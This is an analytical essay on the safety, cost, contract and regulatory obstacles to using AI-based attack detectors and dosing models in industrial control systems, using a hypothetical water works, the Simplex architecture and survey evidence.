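Approval rules help little if the vendor can change the software without the operator's approval. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was a small file of detection content that used 21 input fields where the installed software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

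Many customers had chosen to run an older, proven version of the software, but that setting did not cover content files, so their computers crashed too. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them. New weights or thresholds for an AI-based detector could reach a plant the same way, as data that nobody counts as a software change. An operator who wants to prevent this needs a contract that covers every file that alters the detector's behaviour, and a network that blocks updates until someone at the plant releases them. Holding updates back also makes them less useful, because detection content helps most when an attack is new.

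A vendor can also lose the right to supply a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Six months before the withdrawal, CISA and its partners had warned that foreign companies may have to follow their governments' directions against a customer's interests. They presumably had other governments in mind, but the warning applies equally to a European water company that relies on an American model.

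A language model hosted by its developer is unlikely to control a pump, so a withdrawal of this kind would mostly affect office work and the analysis of alerts. If the water works used such a model to sort its detector's alerts, it would have had to do without the model for 19 days or switch to another. If validation took two weeks, a replacement would have been ready five days before the original came back. An operator can avoid most of this disruption by validating a second model in advance or keeping staff who can sort the alerts. A model stored on the plant's own computers would keep running if the vendor's service stopped, although the operator might still lose updates and support.

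## Does keeping AI away from the controls remove the difficulty?

Keeping AI away from the controls removes part of the difficulty. On the caution view, the water works should let its sealed dosing model read exported data and recommend a chlorine dose, while a person or a simple, proven controller decides what the pump does. Engineers then no longer have to show that the model can't disrupt a PLC, and they can replace the model without waiting for a maintenance window. But a wrong dose does the same harm when a person enters it, and some wrong doses look ordinary. AI-based detectors gain less from this separation because most of them already only raise alerts.

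### Exporting data in one direction

CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends selected data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. When data must reach the business network, they recommend sending it one way through a staging area that staff can audit. At the water works, the historian could send flow, temperature and cloudiness once a minute to the vendor's device, installed outside the control network. The device displays a dose on its own screen, and someone on shift types it into the SCADA system. A data diode can physically enforce this one-way flow because it has a light transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so no message can travel back.

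If the model has no access to the controls, an intruder who takes it over can change the number on the screen but can't send a command to a PLC. However, the plant still sends the model any false cloudiness reading along with the true ones, and a person still types the resulting bad advice into the controls.

Exported data can also help an attacker. The agencies single out network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams, which stay useful to intruders for years. Pressure and flow readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form. The water works can limit the exposure by exporting only the readings the model needs. It could also keep the device on site if the vendor's product works without an internet connection.

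### Fixed limits on the dose

Some of the chlorine that a plant adds reacts with organic matter and other substances in the water. The amount used up this way is the chlorine demand, and what remains to keep the water disinfected is the residual:

residual = dose − demand.

Suppose the water works needs a residual between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and aims for 1, while demand ranges from 0.5 on a clear day to 2.5 after a storm. The right dose is then between 1.5 and 3.5, and engineers can program the PLC to reject any dose outside that range.

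| Conditions | Recommended dose (mg/l) | Limit check | Residual at that dose (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, demand 0.5 | 15 | Refuses | 14.5, far too high |
| Clear day, demand 0.5 | 3 | Accepts | 2.5, too high |
| After a storm, demand 2.5 | 0.35 | Refuses | None |
| After a storm, demand 2.5 | 2 | Accepts | None |
| After a storm, demand 2.5 | 3.5 | Accepts | 1, as intended |

The check catches misplaced decimal points and crude attacks, but it misses any wrong dose that would be right on a different day, because its limits have to allow for conditions across the whole year. An attacker who makes stormy water look clear to the model would cause this kind of error.

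Engineers could tighten the limits by estimating demand from the cloudiness and accepting only doses close to that estimate. This would stop the dose of 2 after a storm, unless the cloudiness reading was false, because then both the model's dose and the limit would be wrong. CISA and its partners suggest using alternative sensors as a safeguard. For example, a chlorine analyser downstream would show the residual falling even if the cloudiness reading was false.

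A cap on how fast the dose may change gives staff more time to notice an error, but it can also cause harm. If a storm raises demand by 2 milligrams per litre in four hours and the dose may rise by only 0.2 an hour, the residual falls from 1 to zero in three hours and 20 minutes.

### A simple controller that can take over

If the operator wants the model to set the dose directly, the Simplex architecture offers more protection than fixed limits. Lui Sha and others proposed it in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. A plant faces similar problems with a retrained model.

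In the notation of *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a high-performance controller *C*<sub>p</sub> and a high-assurance controller *C*<sub>a</sub> each propose an action for the current state *x*, and a decision module chooses between them. A common form of the switching rule is:

- apply *C*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) if *C*<sub>a</sub> could still keep the plant safe from every state that might follow;
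- otherwise apply *C*<sub>a</sub>(*x*).

Engineers have to prove only that the decision module and *C*<sub>a</sub> work. *C*<sub>p</sub> can be a neural network that nobody at the plant can inspect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that *C*<sub>p</sub> can even be a human pilot, so the same arrangement could guard against a bad dose that someone at the water works enters on the model's advice. The fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the controller it replaces (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)). In the 2021 paper's aircraft example, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that avoids hitting the ground.

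The hardest part is designing the switching rule, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). For a self-driving vehicle, that paper's method calculates every position the vehicle could soon reach and switches if any overlaps with an obstacle. At the water works, the equivalent would be to calculate every residual that could occur before the next measurement.

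Suppose the treated water passes through a fully mixed tank that holds one hour's flow, and an analyser measures the residual *r* there every *t* minutes. In the worst case for underdosing, the model chooses the lowest permitted dose, 1.5, just as demand peaks at 2.5. The incoming water then uses up chlorine already in the tank, and by the next measurement the residual has fallen to

(*r* + 1) · e<sup>−*t*/60</sup> − 1.

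To keep this above 0.5, the decision module lets the model act only if

*r* ≥ 1.5 · e<sup>*t*/60</sup> − 1.

With a measurement every five minutes, the lower threshold is 0.63. The same reasoning applied to overdosing gives an upper threshold of 1.37. Between these thresholds, the model sets the dose; otherwise the fallback does.

The fallback can be crude, dosing 3.5 when the residual is below 1 and 1.5 when it is above. A dose of 3.5 gives the incoming water a residual of at least 1 even at peak demand, and a dose of 1.5 gives it at most 1 even at the lowest demand. The tank therefore always moves back towards 1, which an engineer can check on one sheet of paper. The residual would vary more than under a good model, but it would stay within the safe range.

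The arrangement depends on fast measurements. If the analyser reported less often than about every 17 minutes, the two thresholds would cross and the decision module could never let the model act. Hourly laboratory samples would therefore be too slow. A real tank also mixes unevenly, and chlorine keeps reacting for hours, so engineers would need wider margins.

The proof also depends on its assumptions about the plant. If a new source of raw water raised peak demand to 3.5, the fallback's highest dose would leave no residual. Engineers would still have to respond to drift, but by revising a short calculation instead of retraining a model. An attacker who falsified the analyser's readings would defeat both the decision module and the fallback, which is a good reason to install a second analyser.

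In the original design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over, so a single false trigger would keep the dosing model out of use until someone intervened. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to switch back and to retrain the neural controller during operation. One test case was an artificial pancreas, which, like a chlorine dosing system, decides how much of a substance to deliver. For a plant, though, retraining during operation would bring back the approval problem.

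*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the fallback controller's commands as the system runs, so engineers don't have to prove the fallback safe in advance. The method uses no internal information about either controller, so it could suit a plant whose conventional dosing controller is also a sealed vendor product. The case studies involved groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. Engineers can predict an aircraft's motion far better than the chemistry of river water, so the method may have to be much more conservative at a water works.

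### People who approve the advice

CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved in the decisions. They advise operators to put recommendations from more passive systems through the plant's existing change-management process. They also think language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT.

A person can use information the dosing model doesn't have, such as a laboratory result or a phone call about a spill upstream. But a model that recommends a dose every 15 minutes produces 96 recommendations a day, and checking each one for two minutes would take more than three hours. If the model makes one serious mistake a year, staff will see about 35,000 good recommendations for every bad one. Most people would probably stop checking carefully long before the mistake.

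The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is wrong. The water works could also have staff write down their own estimate before seeing the model's. In training exercises, it could include a few wrong doses and count how many of them staff approve. Requiring approval only for changes above 0.3 milligrams per litre would save time, but an attacker could then change the dose in smaller steps.

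### Which requirements remain

| Arrangement | White-box access | Labelled attack data | Intrusive testing | Frequent retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Still useful for finding hidden flaws | A detector still needs attacks to show what it misses | Largely avoided, because the model can't send anything to the plant | Still needed, but new versions need not wait for a maintenance window |
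| Fixed limits | Not needed to stop doses outside the limits | Not needed; the limits come from chemistry | Engineers can test the limits on a rig | Still needed for accuracy within the limits |
| Simplex | Not needed for the harms that the switching rule covers | Not needed | Still needed for the switchover, on a rig or during an outage | Not needed for safety, but engineers must recheck the assumptions when the plant changes |
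| Human approval | Still useful, since staff can't see why the model chose a dose | No change | Partly avoided, if staff can recognise bad advice | No change; drift makes the advice worse |

Fixed limits and Simplex do little for a detector that only raises alerts. Engineers can define a safe range for a chlorine dose but not for an alert, which is either right or wrong.

None of these arrangements is straightforward if the AI is built into equipment that the plant already depends on. CISA and its partners cite built-in models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency, and they expect future devices to use AI for engineering and modifying control. If the vendor had built the dosing model into the pump's controller, the water works could not move it, and could switch it off only if the product and the contract allowed this. Engineers might still place a separate PLC between the controller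 and the pump to enforce the limits, if the vendor would still support the equipment.

### Slow approval and fast attacks

Waiting for a person to approve a chlorine dose usually does little harm, because river water tends to change over hours, but waiting for approval to respond to an intruder can do much more. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. He also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

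If staff at the water works reviewed alerts once every eight hours, about four in five intrusions of that length would be over before anyone saw the alerts. But the Argentine intruder had gained only a first foothold and would have needed further steps to reach a pump.

The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and have staff review the response afterwards, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

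Some evidence concerns OT directly. In August, US agencies issued an advisory about attacks on Siemens PLCs (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). The security company Frenos later tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest US model with public weights succeeded in 5.2% (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The models received information about their targets and only had to write a plan, so the results don't show that they could carry one out. Frenos did not name the models, which makes its tests hard to repeat.

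The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it has seen was new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, the rise in AI-driven attacks is a better reason to fix exposed devices and weak passwords than to rush an AI-based detector into service.

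That could change quickly. In November, the agency's chief forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). In December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. An operator that needs two years to buy, test and approve a detector would have to start now to have it running in time.

Automatic responses have their own risks. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that a mistaken defensive action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Outages in the United States that autumn give his argument some support. Johnson writes that they appear to come partly from the mass patching of flaws that AI had found.

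Chismon and the FBI disagree less than they seem to, because the danger depends on which action is automated. In its framework, the NCSC judges automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Revoking one stolen office password affects one person, and staff can restore access within minutes. Isolating the SCADA server would leave the PLCs running but prevent control room staff from monitoring the plant, and stopping the chlorine pump could send undisinfected water to customers. The water works could reasonably automate the password response while keeping a person in charge of the other two.

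### Defences without machine learning

Network separation keeps the plant's controllers off the internet and apart from the office network. It needs no model, labelled attacks or retraining. It would stop attackers who reach a utility's PLCs directly from the internet, the route that Water Online's *SWAN Corner* describes. Support for stricter oversight and more funding grew after the August 2026 attacks on US water utilities, which investigators suspect groups linked to Iran carried out (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*).

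Separation gives little protection against a contractor's infected laptop, a compromised vendor update or an employee who misuses legitimate access. A remote-maintenance connection also breaches the separation, and an attacker with stolen credentials can use that connection.

A hard-wired safety trip protects the process even after an intruder has taken over the PLC. At the water works, a float switch in the intake tank could cut power to the inlet pump when the water gets too high, through a relay that no software controls, so a remote attacker couldn't reprogram it. Engineers can also choose equipment that is physically unable to do much harm. A chlorine pump that delivers at most 240 grams an hour can't raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre when the flow is 60 cubic metres an hour, but the dose can reach 12 milligrams per litre if the flow drops to 20 cubic metres an hour at night.

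Trips work best when stopping the equipment makes the plant safe. Cutting power to the chlorine pump would stop an overdose but make an underdose worse. To protect customers from an underdose, the trip would have to stop water leaving the plant, which would cut off their supply once the stored water ran out. An attacker who could set off the trip could therefore cause a shortage without contaminating anything. Engineers must also test trips regularly, which can mean interrupting the process, so even these defences can require intrusive testing.

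An ordinary alarm on a separate chlorine analyser would cover the most worrying case in the earlier table, the dose of 2 after a storm. If the tank started with a residual of 1, the alarm would sound after about 24 minutes, when the residual reached 0.5. The alarm would fail if the intruder also falsified the analyser's reading. An AI-based detector that compared many readings might detect that they were inconsistent, but the poor results on attacks left out of training give the operator little reason to rely on it.

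## Are money, staff and contracts the larger obstacle?

For small operators, money and staff are probably the larger obstacle, since many of their plants lack even basic protection. The evidence is weaker for large operators, because some have money for security and still hesitate to adopt AI defences. Contracts are an obstacle for both, because they often don't specify who must act on an alert or who pays if a defence stops the plant.

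### What Croatian integrators see in plants

Katulić and colleagues held three focus groups with 11 people, including directors and engineers, from four Croatian system integrators. The companies work in energy, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and food and drink. Participants had come across firewalls most often, followed by virtual private networks and intrusion detection. But the intrusion detection was usually on the office network, and participants could name few protections designed for industrial systems. Some plants had a single undivided network, so an intruder who got in anywhere could reach every controller.

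Many owners thought attackers would prefer someone bigger, an attitude one participant summed up as "Who would attack us when there are many more interesting targets?" Owners often left security out of the budget even for new plants, where it is cheapest to include. Participants thought that pharmaceutical companies and parts of the energy sector took the risk most seriously, and that water and wastewater companies took it least seriously. Smaller clients could not afford engineers with the right skills.

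These findings fit the capacity view, but two others don't. Participants said that some large companies had spent a lot of time and money on security and still had few protections in place. Hiring outside staff also does not help much if the detectors they rely on are poor. Some plants had tried to solve their staffing problem by paying an outside security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches its clients' systems for attacks, but these services raised so many false alarms and missed so many real problems that participants found them hard to work with.

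After an incident, the integrators usually restored a backup without looking for the cause. One owner wanted to record the cost of replacing equipment infected with ransomware as 100 metres of new cable. Habits like these also help explain why labelled recordings of attacks are rare.

A sample of eleven people from one small country can't show how common these problems are, and Katulić and colleagues warn against generalising to the rest of Europe. Directors sat in the same sessions as their own engineers, which may have discouraged frank answers. None of the four companies specialised in water, so the participants' low opinion of that sector may rest on less experience. But the same themes came up in all three groups, and other research that Katulić and colleagues cite partly supports them. Plant owners at ten Norwegian companies also reported a shortage of resources, and respondents in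 a survey of 375 people in the energy industry named lack of skills among the biggest threats to security.

The interviews with industrial security experts mentioned earlier, which Nunes and colleagues published in 2024, suggest that products need to be redesigned instead. If products go unused because their designers misjudged the users, a bigger budget would only buy more products that don't fit. Katulić and colleagues similarly suspect that disappointment among people who tried industrial security products may explain why Croatian plants have almost none. Both explanations are opinions, and a record of products that operators tried and rejected would be stronger evidence.

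### What larger surveys find about money and staff

The SANS Institute surveyed 696 practitioners for its 2026 report on industrial security. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Zorz, 2026) reports that dedicated operational technology (OT) detection platforms caught 38% of the year's incidents, more than any other method, yet 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding them. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* states that a company that sells such platforms was a sponsor.

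Budget was the most common answer, but 57% of respondents did not give it. People who work in security also have reason to say that security needs more money. The 38% is hard to interpret too. Plants without monitoring may never notice some incidents, so the survey probably counts more incidents at plants with monitoring.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. CyberScoop reports that many power and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement. But staff shortages can also encourage adoption. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of the SANS respondents were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible shortages, and that real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment.

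In PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights*, 816 leaders of industrial companies also ranked shortages of knowledge and skills as the top two barriers to using AI for cyber defence. PwC sells advice on AI and cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

Other sources list several obstacles without separating them. In their report on the CSET workshop, Crichton and colleagues write that poorer providers need data for training models as well as money and staff. That need is close to one of the four requirements, labelled data, so a plant can be short of resources because a defence requires so much. The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations are based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry, but the recommendations cover too many subjects to show which problem stops most operators. *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security*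 (2026), a SANS presentation sponsored by the security company OPSWAT, lists poor data and the risk of disrupting operations among the limits on AI for defending OT. Those limits fit the redesign and caution views better than the capacity view.

Surveys of this kind also depend on how well organisations know their own plants. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders by Honeywell, which makes control equipment. 88% called their security programmes mature, but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. In another survey, 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected device (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). An operator who doesn't know what is on the network will struggle to decide where to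 put even a good detector.

### Organisations that have money

If money and staff were the whole problem, organisations with plenty of both should have adopted AI defences already. Nuclear power stations would be the best test of this, but banks are a partial substitute because they spend heavily on security and are strictly supervised. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) examines how banks use AI for threat intelligence, the work of collecting and analysing information about attackers. It draws on six interviews and 14 survey responses from banks and consultancies.

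Eight of the 14 respondents said they used AI infrequently for this purpose because they could not interpret its results or get enough assurance about them. Ten expected AI to become central within five years. In the interviews, the researchers also found what they call a "license-first trap", in which a bank gets an AI tool because a vendor bundled it with something else, then never fits it into the analysts' work. Only one of the 12 publications they reviewed reported a pilot or a system in use.

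These results favour the caution view over the capacity view, although some banks also lacked people who understood both AI and security. The sample is tiny, and a wrong report about an attacker does not directly affect physical equipment such as valves. Water companies therefore have a stronger reason for caution than banks, and they have much less money to spend on addressing it.

Oil and gas companies may be a closer comparison. BriefGlance's *Oil and Gas Operators Overestimate Cyberattack Detection Capabilities* summarises a 2026 survey of US decision-makers, 94% of whom had approved or were reviewing unplanned spending on OT security. Only 16% used continuous OT monitoring, while 87% were confident of detecting a breach within 24 hours. The organisational barrier they named most often was the cultural gap between IT and OT staff. The summary is second-hand, and the new money may not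 have reached the plants yet, but these companies seem able to afford a detector.

Industrial companies can also find money for AI that promises savings. *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*, in Help Net Security, reports a Cisco survey in which 61% of organisations were deploying AI at scale, mainly to raise productivity and cut costs, and 87% expected results within two years. An attack detector cannot promise such returns, because it only reduces the loss from an attack that may never come. If one of these companies has a small security budget, that is partly because it has chosen to spend on other things.

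### Passive monitoring as a test

Passive network monitoring avoids most of the four requirements, so it can be used to test the redesign view against the capacity view. A sensor receives a copy of the plant's traffic and uses it to identify the devices present. It raises an alert when traffic matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. The vendor supplies the known attacks and the plant supplies only normal traffic, so nobody has to record attacks on site. The sensor needs no access to any other model's internals and sends nothing to the controllers.

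Connecting the sensor may still have to wait for a maintenance window if the plant needs a new switch or cable tap, and the usual pattern must be relearned when the plant changes. But this is far less than most research detectors need, and Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* describes commercial products that already work this way.

Most operators should have bought passive monitoring by now if demanding requirements were the main obstacle, but few should have if the main obstacle were money and staff.

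SANS has asked about OT monitoring for several years, and its *2024 ICS/OT cybersecurity survey reveals significant progress* compares 2019 with 2024. The following year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), had 330 respondents and was sponsored by Acronis, a backup and security company. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos's estimate of the share of networks rather than organisations.

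| What the figure covers | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, 2019 | Use OT-specific monitoring | 33% | SANS |
| Survey respondents, 2024 | Use OT-specific monitoring | 52% | SANS |
| Survey respondents, 2025 | Have OT-specific detection | 49% | Christopher |
| Survey respondents, 2025 | Have full visibility of the supervisory level (SCADA) | 10% | Christopher |
| US oil and gas decision-makers, 2026 | Use continuous OT monitoring | 16% | BriefGlance |
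| OT networks worldwide | Have visibility and monitoring | Under 10% | Help Net Security |

None of these figures is for passive monitoring alone, although it is probably the core of most of what they count. They also differ less than they seem to, because an organisation that monitors only one of its 50 plants can still answer yes to a survey. If half of all operators had monitoring and each covered a fifth of its networks, only 10% of networks would have it, close to Dragos's estimate. Dragos sells monitoring and benefits if people think most of the market is still unprotected, but Christopher's survey also found low coverage inside plants, which suggests that Dragos's estimate is plausible.

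The result partly supports both views. Use of monitoring rose by more than half in five years, which would be surprising if operators could not afford it at all. About half of Christopher's respondents had OT-specific detection, but only one in five ran exercises in which testers imitate attackers, which are more intrusive. The redesign view predicts this difference, although the exercises also take more specialist staff. Yet most networks probably still have no monitoring, even though products that require little from operators have been on sale for years. Reducing the requirements seems to help operators that already have some money and staff, but to do little for the rest.

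AI-based tools follow a similar pattern. In a Takepoint Research survey sponsored by two security vendors and the trade publication Industrial Cyber, 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function (Nozomi Networks, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026). Network monitoring and anomaly detection was among the most common uses, at 31.5%. Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form*, an editorial plan based on the survey, attributes limited deployment to old systems, patchy data, thin staffing and vendors that are still new to OT, so money does not stand out as the main obstacle here either.

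### What else could explain the figures

Law is the most obvious alternative explanation. NERC's CIP-015-1, the monitoring standard for the US grid, has its first deadlines in 2028, and a utility may buy a sensor to comply, whatever the product requires. In Christopher's survey, 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules, and regulated facilities were ahead in every type of technology. High use in electricity would therefore be weak evidence that low requirements persuade operators. Water companies would provide a better test because they have no equivalent US rule.

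Operators may also buy passive monitoring to get an inventory of their equipment. The most common new technology in Christopher's survey was for listing and seeing equipment, which half of respondents had installed or expanded in the previous year. A sensor that produces an inventory is useful from its first day, even if nobody reads its alerts.

The effect of an operator's size is harder to study because small operators rarely appear in surveys. *Persistent Challenges*, by the security vendor TXOne, covers only large enterprises and assumes that smaller ones have the same problems or soon will. Most SANS respondents work in industrial security, so a waterworks with no such employee is unlikely to be represented. This bias makes monitoring look more common than it is, and money and staff look like smaller obstacles than they are.

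A trial could separate these explanations. If a government gave free sensors to 100 small water companies and helped half of them handle the alerts, the difference in use between the two groups would show how much staffing matters. If neither group used the sensors, the product would probably be the problem.

### Who pays for a detector

Besides buying a detector, a company has to pay people to respond to its alerts, which can come at any hour. Keeping one qualified person always on duty takes about five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them. Investigating the alerts takes much less time. In the earlier example of false alerts that come in runs, the water works had about 26 false incidents a year. If each takes three hours to investigate, that is 78 hours, or about two working weeks, which even a small company could manage.

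If 20 plants shared a monitoring centre, each would pay for only a quarter of a person. But the centre's staff would not know that the water works flushes its filters on the first Monday of the month, and would have to ring someone who does. This lack of local knowledge may be one reason the Croatian integrators saw so many wrong alerts from outside services.

Even then, a detector may cost a small company more than it saves. Suppose the water works expects one serious attack in 50 years, which would cost it $2 million, and a detector would halve the loss. The detector saves an average of $20,000 a year. If it costs $50,000 a year to run, the manager is right to refuse it on financial grounds. But if the attack would also cost customers $5 million in illness and lost business, the detector is worth $70,000 a year to the company and its customers combined. The company has no reason to count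 its customers' losses unless the law makes it pay for them. Alternatively, customers could fund the detector through higher water bills, or the government could fund it with a grant.

These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate with much confidence how often one plant will be attacked. But they show how a defence could need no labelled attacks, intrusive tests or retraining and still be a poor purchase for the company that pays for it.

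### Who is liable when a defence stops a plant

In the Croatian accounts, outside services mostly give advice, and maintenance contracts leave all responsibility with the owner. If a service warns the water works at night that an intruder has reached the dosing controller, the night shift has to choose between stopping the pumps, which may cut off customers for nothing, and waiting, which may let the attack continue. The water works, not the service, bears the consequences of a wrong choice.

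Katulić and colleagues found that often neither the integrator nor the owner knew who was supposed to receive an alert. An international standard, IEC 62443-2-4, already sets security requirements for integrators and maintenance companies, but participants' answers suggested that these are rarely written into contracts. Katulić and colleagues propose ready-made contract templates for each sector. A template for the water works might cover the following cases.

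| What goes wrong | If the contract is silent | What the contract could say |
|---|---|---|
| An alert arrives and nobody responds | Each side assumes that the other was watching | A named person, a deputy and a time limit |
| Staff stop the pumps after a false alert | The water works bears the loss | Staff who followed the agreed procedure are not to blame |
| The detector itself stops the pumps | The parties argue over the vendor's general liability limit | A separate limit for losses from automatic actions |
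| An update disables the SCADA server | The integrator restores a backup and may charge for it | The vendor pays for the repair and proves the cause |

Vendors are unlikely to accept unlimited liability. After a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and threatened to sue. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, and Delta sued that October. A vendor that sells a detector for $50,000 a year could not stay in business if one false shutdown cost it several million dollars, so it will refuse the risk or charge for it.

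This gives operators a reason to buy detectors that only raise alerts, whatever they think of the technology. It also makes caution about the technology hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity to adopt it, because a plant manager who won't let a detector control the pumps may fear a software failure, a lawsuit or both. Insurance could spread the risk, but an insurer would want to know how often such detectors fail, and there are no long trouble-free records to show this.

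Dependence on vendors weakens an operator's negotiating position. In the 2026 SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down or could not operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Muncaster reports that only 20% had a fully working programme for managing supplier risks.

### Whether regulation changes behaviour or paperwork

The EU's NIS2 directive is meant to change these incentives. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and managers can be held personally responsible. It requires companies to manage risks and handle incidents, but not to use any particular detector.

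The Croatian participants disagreed about its effect. In about half of the answers, they predicted that it would make owners invest, mostly for fear of fines. In the other half, they expected owners to do only the minimum needed to comply. Several people gave both answers. One worried that lawyers, instead of specialists, would end up managing security. Another remembered a plant owner who kept looking for a company that would declare the plant compliant, although earlier safety assessments had found errors. Some expected consultants to sell worthless compliance programmes while the rules were new.

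Survey evidence from places with older rules is more encouraging, but thin. Among respondents in Christopher's survey with compliance programmes, 72% had increased their investment in logging, monitoring and detection because of regulation. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half as many with financial losses or risks to safety. The difference in harm rests on very few cases. About 73 of the 330 respondents had an incident, and 13% of incidents (about nine) led to financial loss or compromised data, while 8% (about six) put safety or reliability at risk. These were divided between regulated and unregulated sites, so one or two different answers could have removed the difference. Regulated companies also tend to be larger, which may have helped them to limit the damage.

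People who work under the NERC standards, the American grid rules, seem to think them useful but incomplete. In an unpublished survey that Katulić and colleagues cite, 77% of respondents agreed that the standards were necessary for security, and 70% thought they were not enough on their own.

NIS2 also generally exempts the operators with the least capacity, those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, although governments can include some of them. Many small waterworks will fall below these thresholds unless they belong to a larger utility or a local authority. Lowering the thresholds would subject them to the rules without giving them the staff to comply. In Christopher's survey, organisations with fewer than ten regulated facilities accounted for nearly 40% of possible violations, which he takes as a sign that they may need more resources.

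The evidence a rule requires from operators probably matters as much as which operators it covers. A company can satisfy a requirement to own a monitoring system by installing a sensor and ignoring it. A requirement to record who answered each alert, how long it took and what they found would be harder to meet without investigating the alerts. It would also produce a record of real alerts labelled with their causes, which plants and researchers both lack.
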